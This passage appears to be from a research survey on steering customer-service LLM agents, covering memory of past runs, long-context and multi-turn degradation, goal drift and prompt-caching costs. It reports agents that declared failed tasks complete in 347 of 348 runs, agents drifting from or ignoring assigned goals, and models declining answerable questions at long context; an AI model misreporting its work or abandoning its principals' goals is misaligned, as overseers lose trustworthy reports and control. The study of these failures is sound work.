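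If GPT-5 had failed each version independently at its original rate, it would have passed all ten 66% of the time. It passed all ten more often than that, so its failures were concentrated in certain tasks.

Rewording was the least harmful change. GPT-5 passed the original and all three reworded versions in 90.4% of cases, compared with 88.7% for changed requirements or tasks and 86.5% for extra requirements. Small changes in content can matter more than wording. With Qwen3-8B, raising a limit from 600 to 610 words made many prompts fail. For strong models, a second request in the same message is probably a bigger problem than an unusual way of asking for a refund. But Dong and colleagues used single prompts about the form of an answer and didn't test whether an agent recognises which policy applies to a customer's message.

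### Inferences from text in the context

To handle a new combination, an agent often has to draw a conclusion that its guidance doesn't state. If one policy entry treats gift returns as returns and another requires proof of purchase for all returns, the agent should ask for proof when someone returns a gift. Developers could instead fine-tune the model on such policies, so it matters which method leaves the model better able to combine them.

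Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same information in context and through finetuning. Most of it used invented words, so the model couldn't rely on earlier knowledge. For example, given that "femp are more dangerous than glon", the model had to choose between a statement that glon are less dangerous than femp and one that they are more dangerous. Other questions required it to combine two statements into a third.

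On both kinds of question, the model generalised better from text in its context than from fine-tuning. The difference was largest on an existing set of descriptions of fictional celebrities, where the test reversed the order of name and description. The model was almost always right with the descriptions in its context and almost always wrong after fine-tuning, because it then preferred names it had seen as answers during training. It also did better with text in its context in a preliminary test of an invented mathematical procedure, where it had to apply rules in combinations it hadn't seen.

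Context's advantage over fine-tuning nearly disappeared when the text stated only one fact about a category, the larger category it belonged to, and the model had to infer the rest. Of the tests, this one is most like a new topic. Fine-tuning also matched context, and often beat it, when the researchers first had a model write out the inferences and added them to the training data. A developer can do the same for a policy by writing out the consequences of combined rules. Lampinen and colleagues mostly tested factual statements with multiple-choice questions on one 2024 model, so the results are weak evidence of how an agent behaves over a whole conversation.

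### Agents that follow past runs

When an agent retrieves one of its own earlier runs, its new output tends to resemble the old one more closely the more similar the two tasks are. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) call this experience-following in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*. This correlation alone doesn't prove copying, because similar tasks often have similar correct answers, so the researchers also varied which runs the agents stored.

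The experiments used three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer clinicians' questions about medical records, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks on a network. Each started with records of 100 to 180 runs, and some versions added more as they worked.

| Runs the agent added | Medical records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
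| All | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Those a model judged good | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Those that agreed with the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing every run made two of the agents worse than storing none. To find out why, the researchers repeated the driving test with the same retrieved examples but replaced the agent's stored outputs with correct ones. Performance improved at once, and the gap between the two versions widened over time when the agent stored everything or relied on a model to judge what to store. An early mistake thus led to a similar mistake in a later run, and the agent stored that one too.

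Some records didn't help even though the tasks looked alike. Deleting records that the agent had repeatedly retrieved with poor results raised accuracy on medical records from 38.9% to 42.7% when the researchers judged results against the correct answers. When a model judged them instead, the same kind of deletion lowered the network agent's accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%.

Xiong and colleagues also tested a change of topic by sorting the tasks into three groups and running the groups one after another. The agents did about as well as when the tasks were in mixed order, in part because they kept adding successful runs from each new group. A shop's agent could adapt this way only after it had handled some conversations on the new topic correctly.

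### When the familiar action is wrong

These experiments do not distinguish misleading examples from merely bad ones. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) did so in *Experience Rot* by giving agents examples that had been correct before the right action changed. They built a small calendar, a task list and a mail client, each in two versions that differed in a single detail. For instance, one version of the calendar read an event's participants from a field named `attendees`, and the other from `guests`. An agent completed a task on one version, then received a similar task on either the same version or the other. If the agent used the outdated field, the calendar accepted the call and stored the event without participants.

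In the hardest condition, the documentation gave the range of a value, such as a priority from 1 to 4, but not which end was highest. Six models succeeded 63% of the time without any earlier task. A successful earlier task on the same version raised this to 100%, while one on the other version lowered it to 23%.

Agents with outdated experience succeeded only 49% of the time even when the tool definition in their context listed the new field. Agents without experience often searched the documentation before acting, but at most 6% of those with experience did. More experience lowered the success rate, from 46% after one earlier task to 26% after ten. When the documentation was complete, the agents reported the task as done in 347 of 348 failed runs.

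Xu and colleagues then tried several remedies:

| Addition | Success with complete documentation | Success with incomplete documentation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 23% |
| Notice that the service had changed | 50% | Not reported |
| Instruction in the system prompt to read the documentation | 29% | Not reported |
| Same instruction next to the request | 99% | 25% |
| Instruction to read back the stored result and correct it | 91% | 69% |

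Reading back the result is the only one of these that worked well in both settings, though it more than doubled the number of model calls. Agents also learned this habit from an example. When the researchers replaced the agent's earlier task with a handwritten one that ended by checking the stored result, success after a change was 88%, compared with 58% when the handwritten task lacked that step. Developers who write sample dialogues could therefore end them with a check, such as looking up the order again after a refund. The study changed only tools, one detail at a time, so it is unknown whether this would help with customers' requests.

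An agent can also fail because two goals look similar, even when its tools haven't changed. *STRATA* (2026) describes an agent that had to find a living thing in ScienceWorld, a text game of science experiments. Its memory system retrieved a procedure for a similar-looking but opposite goal. The agent followed the procedure exactly and scored −100 with one model and −80 with another, while an agent with no memory solved the task. Linking such pairs of tasks in memory, so that retrieving one also retrieves a warning about the other, raised the ScienceWorld score from 78.7 to 89.8 when people added the links and to 96.7 when a program did. The shop could likewise link its kettle dialogue to one in which the agent refuses a refund because the customer broke the kettle.

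Another remedy is to store what stays the same and leave open what varies. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes Claude Opus 5 playing a game in which the controls reverse between levels. In all three runs, the agent carried the old direction into a level where it was wrong. In two of them, it then rewrote its scripts to take the direction as an input, and after the next reversal it found the right value within a few moves. In the third, it replaced the old direction with the new one and made the same mistake again.

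Coding agents have related problems when they use memories from other kinds of programming. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) examined tasks that agents solved without memory but failed with it. Some agents had based their approach on a task that was only superficially similar, some had trusted a remembered check that didn't test the actual requirements, and others had applied a good practice where it didn't belong. According to *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (2026), memory systems generally pass on the selected experience without testing whether its actions and assumptions still fit the current task.

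### Turning past runs into general rules

If concrete runs mislead because of their details, an obvious response is to remove the details. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, a survey of agent memory, describe a progression from storing whole runs, to correcting them, to extracting rules from several runs at once. In simplified form, the last step is

$$K = F(\tau_1, \dots, \tau_m), \qquad |K| \ll \sum_{i=1}^{m} |\tau_i|$$

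where the τ's are similar trajectories, *F* is the procedure that extracts a set of rules *K*, and the vertical bars stand for length. The rules have to be much shorter than the runs and still apply to tasks that none of the runs contained.

In ExpeL, an early method of this kind published in 2024, a model compares each successful run with a list of rules and adds, edits or removes entries. ReasoningBank extracts strategies from both successful and failed runs, and retrieves those from the tasks most similar to the current one. Agentic Context Engineering maintains a playbook of lessons and changes individual entries instead of rewriting the whole text, because repeated rewriting tends to drop details.

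Fang, Isahagian and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems*, explain the idea with online shopping. In their example, one agent empties a cart item by item, which yields a tip to use the single command that would do it. Another fails at checkout because no payment method is set up, then adds one and succeeds, which yields a tip to do the same after that failure. A third checks the cart, address and payment method before it starts, which yields a tip to check all three first. The system removes names and other specifics from subtask descriptions, groups tips from similar subtasks and merges duplicates. On AppWorld tasks that hadn't contributed tips, the share of scenarios in which the agent solved every variant rose by up to 14.3 points. On the complex tasks, that share more than doubled, rising by 28.5 points.

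Extracting a rule requires a guess about why a run succeeded or failed, because the outcome doesn't show which of the many actions mattered. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from ALFWorld, the game of household chores. ExpeL had produced a rule that a certain task is complete once an object lies beside a lit lamp. The run that the rule came from contradicted it, but the agent saw only the rule and failed a task it could solve without memory.

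Lee and colleagues collected 355 failures on tasks that the agent had solved in all three attempts without memory. A judge model traced 52% of them to something in memory. The lesson was wrong in 70 cases and valid but irrelevant to the task in 41. The agent misused a valid lesson in 45 cases and overlooked a better one in 28. The judge found no link to memory in the other 171. Agents also fail by chance on some tasks they solved before. When the researchers reran the agent without memory, it failed 9.7% of the tasks it had usually solved. The rate for the earlier memory methods was similar or higher, so a comparison without such a rerun would overstate the harm from memory.

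Their own system, WikiTrace, keeps each lesson short but links it to a summary of the original run and to the run itself. The agent can open these when a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another or comes from a failed run. With the links, the agent failed 4.5% of the tasks it had usually solved, compared with 6.5% with the same lessons alone. The links recover some of what the lessons leave out, but only if the agent opens them, and agents following outdated habits in the study by Xu and colleagues seldom looked anything up.

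A rule that seems general may also depend on the setting it came from. Lee and colleagues tested several methods with the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on AppWorld's standard tasks and on harder ones that involve apps absent from the stored runs:

| Memory | Standard tasks | New apps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 72.7% |
| ExpeL | 80.5% | 70.0% |
| ReasoningBank | 80.8% | 70.7% |
| WikiTrace's lessons without links | 86.8% | 73.7% |
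| WikiTrace | 89.5% | 75.8% |

ExpeL and ReasoningBank helped by about 5 points on the standard tasks and not at all on the new apps. WikiTrace's gain fell from 14.1 points to 3.1, which is not much more than the variation between repeated trials. Gupta's agent also benefited far less from well-chosen trajectories when the apps were new. So turning runs into rules doesn't ensure that what the agent learned transfers to a new topic.

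Rules written by experts can have the same problem. Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents*, turned experts' diagnoses of failed proofs into a set of procedures. They tested the procedures on 31 small programs in a language where familiar symbols had new meanings (a minus sign could stand for addition). Agents had to write specifications that a proof checker would accept. One group received only the acceptance rules, another also received general advice on planning and checking, and a third received the experts' procedures in the same number of tokens as the general advice. The three groups succeeded on 15, 15 and 19 programs with GPT-5.6 Luna, and on 17, 18 and 16 with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. None of these differences was statistically significant. Few studies of memory include general advice of equal length as a control, so a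 simple reminder to plan and check might produce some of the gains they report.

### The evidence from conversations

Almost none of this evidence comes from open-ended conversations. The exception is a test by Lee and colleagues on the retail tasks of τ³-bench, where the agent deals with a simulated customer. The agent passed 86.8% of tasks without memory, 82.5% with ExpeL, 86.4% with ReasoningBank and 88.2% with WikiTrace. The standard deviation between trials ranged from 1.6 to 5.1 points, so the test doesn't show that any of these methods helps or harms. One reason may be that the agent already did well without memory and had little left to learn.

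Even this test wasn't designed around unforeseen requests. All its customers shop with the same retailer under the same policy, and their requests are variations on cancelling, changing, returning and exchanging orders. A direct test would remove one type of request, such as gift returns, from the examples, the specific rules and the stored policies, then send the agent customers who make that request. It would also need to include cases in which the familiar action is wrong, and count how often the agent asks a question or hands the customer over to a person instead of guessing.

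## Long contexts and long conversations

An agent that handles a gift return correctly in the third message of a conversation may mishandle the same request in the fortieth. By then the context is longer, the agent has taken more turns, and the refund instruction is further back. These changes usually happen together, so worse behaviour late in a conversation doesn't by itself show which one caused it.

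### Length, turns and distance

Context length, the number of turns, and the distance between an instruction and the latest request can vary separately. Pasting a 300-page manual into the first message makes the context long without adding turns. Forty one-line messages add many turns but perhaps only a few thousand tokens. Distance depends on where the developer puts the instruction. An instruction at the top of the system prompt gets further from the latest request with every message, while a copy next to that request stays close however long the context is.

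Length can weaken steering because attention is limited. At each step, an attention head divides a total weight of 1 among all the tokens it can read. If one token of an instruction scores *s* higher than each of the other *n* − 1 tokens, and those all score the same, its share is

$$w = \frac{e^{s}}{e^{s} + (n-1)}$$

With *s* = 8, the share is 75% in a context of 1,000 tokens, 23% at 10,000 and 3% at 100,000. Real models have many heads and can learn to produce larger scores, so the formula shows the effect they must counteract but doesn't predict how well they do.

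Models can also make mistakes when the context contains many similar items. Kutomanov describes a 2025 experiment by Wang and Sun in which a model read a stream of updates to several named values and had to report the latest value of each. Accuracy fell steadily with the logarithm of the number of updates. It also fell when the text stayed the same length but contained more names to track. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy dropped from almost 100% with two names to below 5% with 46. An agent faces a small version of this task when a customer changes the delivery address four times.

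Each turn adds another of the agent's own replies to the context, and these replies can act as examples. If an agent has skipped the identity check twice, its context contains two demonstrations of skipping it, both more recent than the developer's examples. Gumaan's small models tended to repeat a failed tool call that was still in their history, which is the same weakness over a single step.

### Finding facts in a long context

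Early long-context tests asked a model to find one fact in a long text. In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues found that accuracy was highest when the fact was at the beginning or end of the input and noticeably lower when it was in the middle, a pattern called "lost in the middle". In 2025, NoLiMa removed the words shared by the question and the fact, so a model might have to connect a question about a faulty appliance with a sentence about a kettle that stays cold. According to Kutomanov, 11 of the 13 models tested scored less than half as well with 32,000 tokens as they did on short inputs. GPT-4o's score fell from 99.3% to 69.7%.

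Current models mostly do well on the simpler long-context tests, and *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) describes RULER, a standard set of these tests, as largely saturated for frontier models. The position of evidence still matters on some tasks. In *General Decision Models* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev (a model that chooses among fixed options) all used evidence least well when it was near the middle of the context, even when the context was only 4,000 to 16,000 tokens long. This may matter less for standing instructions, which are near the beginning. The middle of an agent's context fills up with the earlier part of the conversation, such as a customer's remark in the fourth message that a toaster was a gift.

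Eliav tested how input length affects the same five models used in the tests with up to 160 rules. A program generated descriptions of 8,780 fictional star systems, guilds and creatures, so the models couldn't know any answers from training. The models read between 2,000 and 512,000 tokens of this text in one of four formats, then answered questions about facts it stated, questions that assumed something false, and questions about facts it never gave.

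Every model recalled 98% to 100% of the stated facts at up to 64,000 tokens. At 128,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 recalled 82% to 87% in three of the four formats but only 38% in plain text, the shortest. Claude Sonnet 5 recalled 85% to 97% at 256,000 tokens and 67% to 87% at 512,000. Gemini 3.5 Flash hardly declined, still recalling 93% to 100% at 512,000.

The models didn't start inventing answers. In 5,760 responses to questions about missing facts, none made one up, and in no condition did a model agree with more than 8.3% of the false assumptions. What rose was the share of questions with a false assumption that the models declined to answer:

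| Model | 2,000 tokens | 16,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 | 512,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0% | 14.2% | 70.4% | 89.6% | | |
| Qwen 27B | 0.8% | 0.0% | 12.5% | 36.2% | | |
| Qwen 35B | 3.8% | 9.6% | 8.8% | 15.4% | | |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.4% | 5.8% | 31.7% | 21.7% | 57.9% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 4.2% | 35.0% | 25.0% |

At 64,000 tokens, Haiku could recall nearly every fact when asked for it directly, but it declined 70% of the questions that required it to correct a mistake. A model that recalls what it has read may therefore still be unable to use it. The absence of invented answers also shows little by itself, because a model that declined every question would invent nothing either. Eliav suggests that training which penalises confident errors may have made models more likely to decline, but didn't test this.

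### Tracking changes and learning patterns

An agent has to do more than recall facts. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between recall, state tracking and pattern learning. State tracking means working out the current state from a long series of changes, such as where a ball is after many swaps of cups or what a file contains after many edits. Pattern learning means predicting a new case from many observed ones, such as a chess player's next move from that player's earlier games.

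Yen and colleagues ran 30 models on inputs of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. Recall stayed fairly constant, while scores on the other two abilities fell, in some cases by as much as 80% between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens. At 512,000 tokens, frontier models such as GPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 were close to perfect on recall. They often did no better on the cup, coin and stock-order tasks than simple strategies that barely use the input. The researchers told the models not to use code for state tracking, so an agent that can query a database may avoid much of this problem. The shop's agent should look up the current delivery address rather than reconstruct it from the conversation.

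The pattern-learning results are relevant to demonstrations. More observations should make prediction easier, and scores sometimes improved at moderate lengths, but they declined at longer ones. One cause was hasty generalisation. For example, GPT-OSS-120B inferred a false rule from two examples in which the answer was the last number in the data, and applied it to the new case.

The length of context a model can handle depends on the difficulty of the task. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) reports that GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 did well on easy tasks at about 128,000 tokens but much worse on harder ones. *Trained Agentic Context Management* reports that performance on OOLONG-synth, which requires combining many items from a document, starts to decline at about 40,000 tokens. A context length that tests safe with simple questions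 is probably too long for an agent that has to apply a policy.

### Requirements kept over 50 turns

In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) tested how long models keep following a user's requirements. They extracted style and format requirements, such as using no pronouns, from real conversations and built 1,400 simulated conversations of 50 turns each. In each turn the user asked something new, and a judge model checked whether the reply met every requirement in force.

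Averaged over eleven models, accuracy fell by 26% between the first turn and the last with one requirement, and by 38% with three. The paper's abstract reports a loss of more than 11% for one requirement, which is closer to the result for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. With three requirements, that model's accuracy fell by 25%.

Accuracy fell by 63% when the user started with one requirement and added two more along the way. This figure exaggerates the effect of time, because the last reply had to meet three requirements and the first only one. In a fairer comparison, models did worse after the third requirement arrived than in conversations where all three applied from the start, so spreading requirements over several messages seems to lower accuracy in itself.

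Two other results help separate the effect of distance from the effect of turns. When the user replaced a requirement with a new one, even at turn 41, accuracy returned to about its first-turn level, so a long conversation didn't prevent the models from following a new instruction. But accuracy then fell faster than it had at the beginning. By then, the context held dozens of replies that didn't meet the new requirement, which may have led the models to return to their earlier behavior, though the experiment didn't test this.

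In another set of conversations, the user added and replaced requirements at random, and each requirement in force was at most 15 turns old. Average accuracy still fell by 27%. When a conversation outgrew a model's context window, the software dropped the oldest messages. This could have affected the main figures by removing a requirement given in the first turn, but it is less likely to explain the fall here because the requirements were more recent.

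Coding agents show a similar decline within a session. In the sessions where McMillan asked for a comment in every function, each further function lowered the odds that the agent would add it by about 5.6%. At that rate, an agent that starts with an 80% chance of adding the comment would have about a 63% chance after 15 more functions. The actual decline was less regular, because it depended on the task and much of it came within the first three or four functions. McMillan noticed the pattern during the analysis and hadn't planned to test for it.

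### The same task in one message or several

Spreading a task over several turns can hurt performance even when the context is short. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) split complete instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. Models became very unreliable. They made mistakes, often before they had all the information, and didn't recover. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) puts the performance loss at about 30% and disputes the explanation. The simulated users were passive and didn't correct a model's wrong assumptions, so the paper attributes much of the loss to a mismatch between what the user meant and what the model inferred. Rewriting the user's input to make the intention explicit recovered a substantial part of the loss.

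*Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (Kartáč, Lango and Dušek, 2026) tested eight models on everyday travel questions, such as which is the last train that arrives before sunset. Each model received the problem both on its own, with the train data attached, and as the final question in a conversation with a booking assistant that had already looked up the trains. Most of the models scored between 0.87 and 0.97 out of 1 on the isolated problems. Scores dropped substantially in the dialogue, and the drop was significant even for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

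The researchers then changed one feature at a time. Merging the user's messages into one raised the scores, and adding a few turns to the isolated version lowered them. Removing the tools often helped, while the instructions to act as an assistant lowered the scores of about half the models. In the dialogue, models gave shorter replies and often answered first and justified the answer afterwards. A template supplied the earlier messages, so the models' own earlier mistakes didn't cause the lower scores. The conversational form alone seems to have led them to reason less before answering. The experiments didn't cover reasoning models, which work through a problem before they reply and may avoid this.

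This is a reason for the shop's agent to collect the facts first (order, date, fault, who is asking) and restate them together before it decides on the refund.

### Drift from an assigned goal

An agent can also drift away from its overall goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had agents manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told them either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions, and invented emails and news articles argued for the opposite. A follow-up, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, measures drift at step *t* as

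$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\left(\frac{B_{\text{goal}} - B_{\text{other}}}{B_{\text{total}}}\right)$$

where *B_goal* is the money in shares that serve the assigned goal, *B_other* the money in shares that serve the competing one, and *B_total* the whole budget. An agent with 80% in the right shares and 20% in the wrong ones has a drift of 0.2.

In a 2025 study by Arike and colleagues, all four models tested drifted from their assigned goals to some degree. The amount of drift depended heavily on wording. Telling an agent that profit was its "one and only goal" and that it should ignore emissions nearly eliminated drift under outside pressure. This wording worked less well when the agent had first pursued a temporary goal and then had to switch back.

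The researchers used this switching task to test how much of the drift came from distance from the system prompt and how much from agents imitating their earlier replies. In one version, they replaced the first phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance explained little of it. In the other version, they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random text. Drift increased with the number of these replies, as it would if the agents were copying them. Most of the correlations behind this second result weren't statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call it only suggestive.

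On the original test, the newer models in the 2026 study, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B, showed essentially no drift over 30 steps of pressure. Only GPT-4o-mini drifted. Menon and colleagues then had the newer models take over from a GPT-4o-mini agent that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. In a second setting, where agents put emergency room patients in order, most models recovered. Resistance to drift therefore depends on the task and on what the history contains. If a developer upgrades to a better model in the middle of a long task, the new model may continue the mistakes in the history it inherits.

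### Repeating instructions and placing them later

When an instruction is far back in the context, the simplest remedy is to repeat it. Kutomanov reports on MMMT-IF, a 2024 test in which users added requirements over a conversation of up to 20 turns. Models fulfilled 81% of the requirements at the first turn and 64% at the last. Repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised this share by an average of 22.3 percentage points, which suggests that much of the failure came from difficulty finding them. In 2026, Mittal found that when a demanding parallel task had lowered adherence, repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt restored it to between 90% and 100% in many cases.

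An instruction's placement can matter even in a short context. Xu and colleagues found that an instruction to read the documentation worked next to the request but not in the system prompt. Eliav compared the system prompt with the user's message and found no consistent advantage for the user's message, but those prompts held a list of rules and a single request, so moving the rules could bring them only slightly closer to the request.

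Repeating everything also brings back the difficulty of following many rules at once. An alternative is to give the agent only the guidance for its current step. Schabert and Peters did this with business procedures, PolicyGuide with a graph of steps, and Gupta and colleagues with snippets at the end of the context. These methods helped agents follow procedures or complete tasks, but they also shortened the guidance or tracked the agent's place in the procedure, so the results can't show how much of the benefit came from having the text nearby in the context.

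### Summaries and fresh contexts

Unlike restating an instruction, compaction removes the old conversation from the context. When the context reaches a set length, the harness prompts the model to summarise its progress, then starts a new conversation with the same system prompt, the original task and the summary. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with limits of 8,000 to 48,000 tokens on six benchmarks, including τ²-bench. Compared with keeping the full history, the change in accuracy ranged from −3.7 to +5.6 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and from −3.3 to +4.4 points for GPT 5.6 Sol. For each model, accuracy fell by more than 2 points in at most 5 of the 22 settings.

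They also tried an extreme version on two benchmarks, in which the agent took one action, updated its summary and started again:

| Model and benchmark | Full history | New context after every action |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, SWE-bench Verified | 70.0% | 70.2% |
| Opus 4.5, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 47.2% | 51.8% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol, SWE-bench Verified | 84.4% | 82.4% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 87.6% | 84.3% |

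These results show that frequent summaries do little harm. They are weaker evidence that summaries reverse the effects of length, because few of the runs were long. With full history, the median run on these two benchmarks peaked at between 17,000 and 32,000 tokens, and performance may decline little at that length.

By contrast, a larger context window helped in a longer test. *EdgeBench* (2026) tested Opus 4.8 with context windows of 200,000 and 1 million tokens on 42 tasks over 12 hours. Both versions could keep files and notes outside the context. The larger window led by 5.8 points after two hours and by 4.4 at the end. Over such long runs, a model may need details that its summaries left out.

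Belcak and colleagues acknowledge that summaries lose information. If an agent tosses coins and must later report one particular toss, a summary of limited length will eventually omit it. They therefore keep the full record in a file that the agent can search. For the shop's agent, a complaint might be reduced to "customer reports faulty kettle", leaving out that the kettle fell in the bath. The agent would search the record only if it suspected that something was missing.

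How a summary affects steering depends on where the guidance was. The system prompt returns word for word in each new context, but a requirement the customer gave in conversation survives only if the summary includes it. Starting a new context also removes the agent's earlier replies and the pattern they set. The summary could still pass on a wrong conclusion, such as "identity verified", in a form that looks more authoritative than the original exchange.

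### How each steering method is exposed

A growing number of turns probably weakens demonstrations the most, because every reply the agent writes acts as another example. For example, two sample dialogues at the top of the context may compete with 40 recent replies in which the agent behaved differently. Following demonstrations also requires something close to pattern learning, which declined with context length in the tests by Yen and colleagues. No study has yet measured how a fixed demonstration's influence changes between the first turn and the fiftieth.

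Written instructions face the same competition but are easier to restate, and restating them restored adherence in the SEQUOR conversations. Editing the system prompt is less dependable. Menon and colleagues let agents pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed the goal in the system prompt to reducing emissions without announcing the change. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended thinking consistently kept pursuing profit, while the GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. If the shop extends its refund period during a conversation, it should add a message that says so.

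Checks written in code don't get weaker as the context grows if their inputs come from the shop's records. But a check that uses the field `item_faulty` can get weaker if the agent fills in that field after 40 turns of conversation. Length can also affect a second model that reads the whole conversation, although that model may be less inclined to continue the pattern of the earlier replies because it didn't write them.

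Retrieval puts text close to the point where the agent uses it, and searching can replace reading a long document in full. When Belcak and colleagues let agents search long inputs with command-line tools instead of putting the whole input in the context, accuracy changed by −0.4 to +40.0 points for Opus 4.5 and rose by 1.0 to 30.9 points for GPT 5.6 Sol. Some of that gain may come from the tools' ability to count and match words exactly. But the selection step can miss things in a long conversation. IBM's matcher reads only the last 20 messages, so it can't use the fact that a customer mentioned a gift 30 messages ago. Results from earlier searches also accumulate in the history unless the harness removes them, so after a long conversation the agent may be choosing between several similar policy entries, only one of which concerns the current request.

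## What each method costs in tokens

Everything the agent reads, including search results, costs money again on every later call for as long as it stays in the history. The cost of guidance therefore depends on its length, how many calls the model makes while the guidance is in its context, and whether the provider has to process it again each time.

### The price of standing guidance

Sending *S* tokens of guidance with each of *N* model calls costs as much as *N* × *S* ordinary input tokens. For example, sending ten 1,000-token sample dialogues with each of 20 calls costs as much as 200,000 input tokens.

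Prompt caching lowers this price. When a model reads a token, it computes intermediate values, called keys and values, that later tokens use to refer back to it. OpenAI explains that its cache stores these values, not the text. If the next request begins with the same text, the model loads them instead of computing them again. The cached tokens still take up room in the context window and affect the reply as before. The cost, in ordinary input tokens, becomes

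$$C = S\,\big(w + (N-1)\,r\big)$$

where *w* is the price of writing a token to the cache and *r* the price of reading it back, both relative to an ordinary input token. With *w* = 1.25 and *r* = 0.1, two calls cost 1.35 × *S* instead of 2 × *S*, so caching pays off the first time the provider reuses the text.

These were the prices in late 2026, according to Anthropic and OpenAI's *Flagship models*:

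| Model | Input and output, per million tokens | *w* | *r* | Cost of *S* over 20 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8, $40 | 1.25 | 0.025 | 1.73 × *S* |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2, $10 | 1.25 | 0.05 | 2.20 × *S* |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (prompts up to 100,000 tokens) | $0.10, $0.50 | 1.25 | 0.1 | 3.15 × *S* |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8, $40 | 1.25 | 0.05 | 2.20 × *S* |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2, $10 | 1.25 | 0.05 | 2.20 × *S* |

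At these write prices, Anthropic keeps the text for five minutes after its last use and OpenAI for at least 30 minutes. Writing costs more if the text is stored longer, with *w* = 2 for an hour at Anthropic and *w* = 2.5 for 12 hours at OpenAI. Google Cloud charges the ordinary input price for writing, so *w* = 1.

The minimum prompt length for caching is 512 tokens on the newest Claude models and 1,024 on GPT-5.6 and later, while Google's *Context caching* lists 4,096 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Lengthening a reused prompt to reach the minimum can save money. OpenAI calculates that a developer who sends the same 221 tokens ten times would pay less after expanding them to 1,024, and suggests adding helpful instructions or examples.

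### Why the beginning has to stay the same

A token's keys and values depend on all the tokens before it. If the harness changes a word near the start of the context, the stored keys and values for everything after that word are no longer valid, even where the text is unchanged. *Callo* (2026), which proposes a way to recover part of the lost computation, points out that the old values won't match in later calls either, because those calls build on the edited text.

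Cost therefore depends heavily on where changing guidance is placed. IBM's platform inserts the guidelines it has matched into the system prompt, ahead of the conversation, so the model has to process the whole conversation again whenever the selection changes. If *H* tokens follow the insertion, this adds (*w* − *r*) × *H* to the cost of that call. Appending the guidelines after the customer's latest message avoids this extra cost because the text before them stays the same. The snippets that Gupta and colleagues placed at the end of the context for a single step were cheap partly for this reason and partly because they were short.

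Workflows that replace the agent's tools at each step, like the one Balaji and colleagues tested, can invalidate the entire cache, because tool descriptions come before the conversation and, at Anthropic, before the system prompt too. OpenAI recommends sending the full list of tools every time and using a separate setting to restrict which ones the model may call.

Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Break the Cache*, measured how much a small change at the start of a prompt adds to the cost. They ran research agents with a 10,000-token system prompt, in 40 sessions for each model and condition. In the baseline, a unique identifier at the top of the system prompt prevented caching, much as a timestamp would. Against this baseline, the best caching strategy for each model lowered costs by 41% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 80% (GPT-5.2). The wait before a reply began fell by only 6% to 31%,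 although OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201* advertises reductions of up to 80%. *TokenPilot* (2026) reports that replacing changing fields with fixed placeholders cut the cost of a set of agent tasks from $8.31 to $4.35.

Developers can also misplace Anthropic's cache marker, which shows where the reusable text ends. If they put it after a timestamp, they pay the write price on every call for text that no later call can reuse, which costs 25% more than not caching.

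Caching even makes it expensive to delete old text, such as policy entries from an earlier topic. If the harness removes *D* tokens and *R* tokens follow them, the next call has to process those *R* tokens again, while each of the remaining *M* calls saves the cost of reading *D*. Deletion pays only if

$$M > \frac{w-r}{r}\cdot\frac{R}{D}$$

With *w* = 1.25 and *r* = 0.05, removing 5,000 tokens that precede another 5,000 lowers the total cost only after more than 24 further calls. *Callo* cites a finding that removing redundant content can cut input by 40% to 60% without lowering success rates, and says agent systems avoid removing it because of this cost. A developer may still want to delete text that misleads the agent.

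### Five additions to the shop's agent

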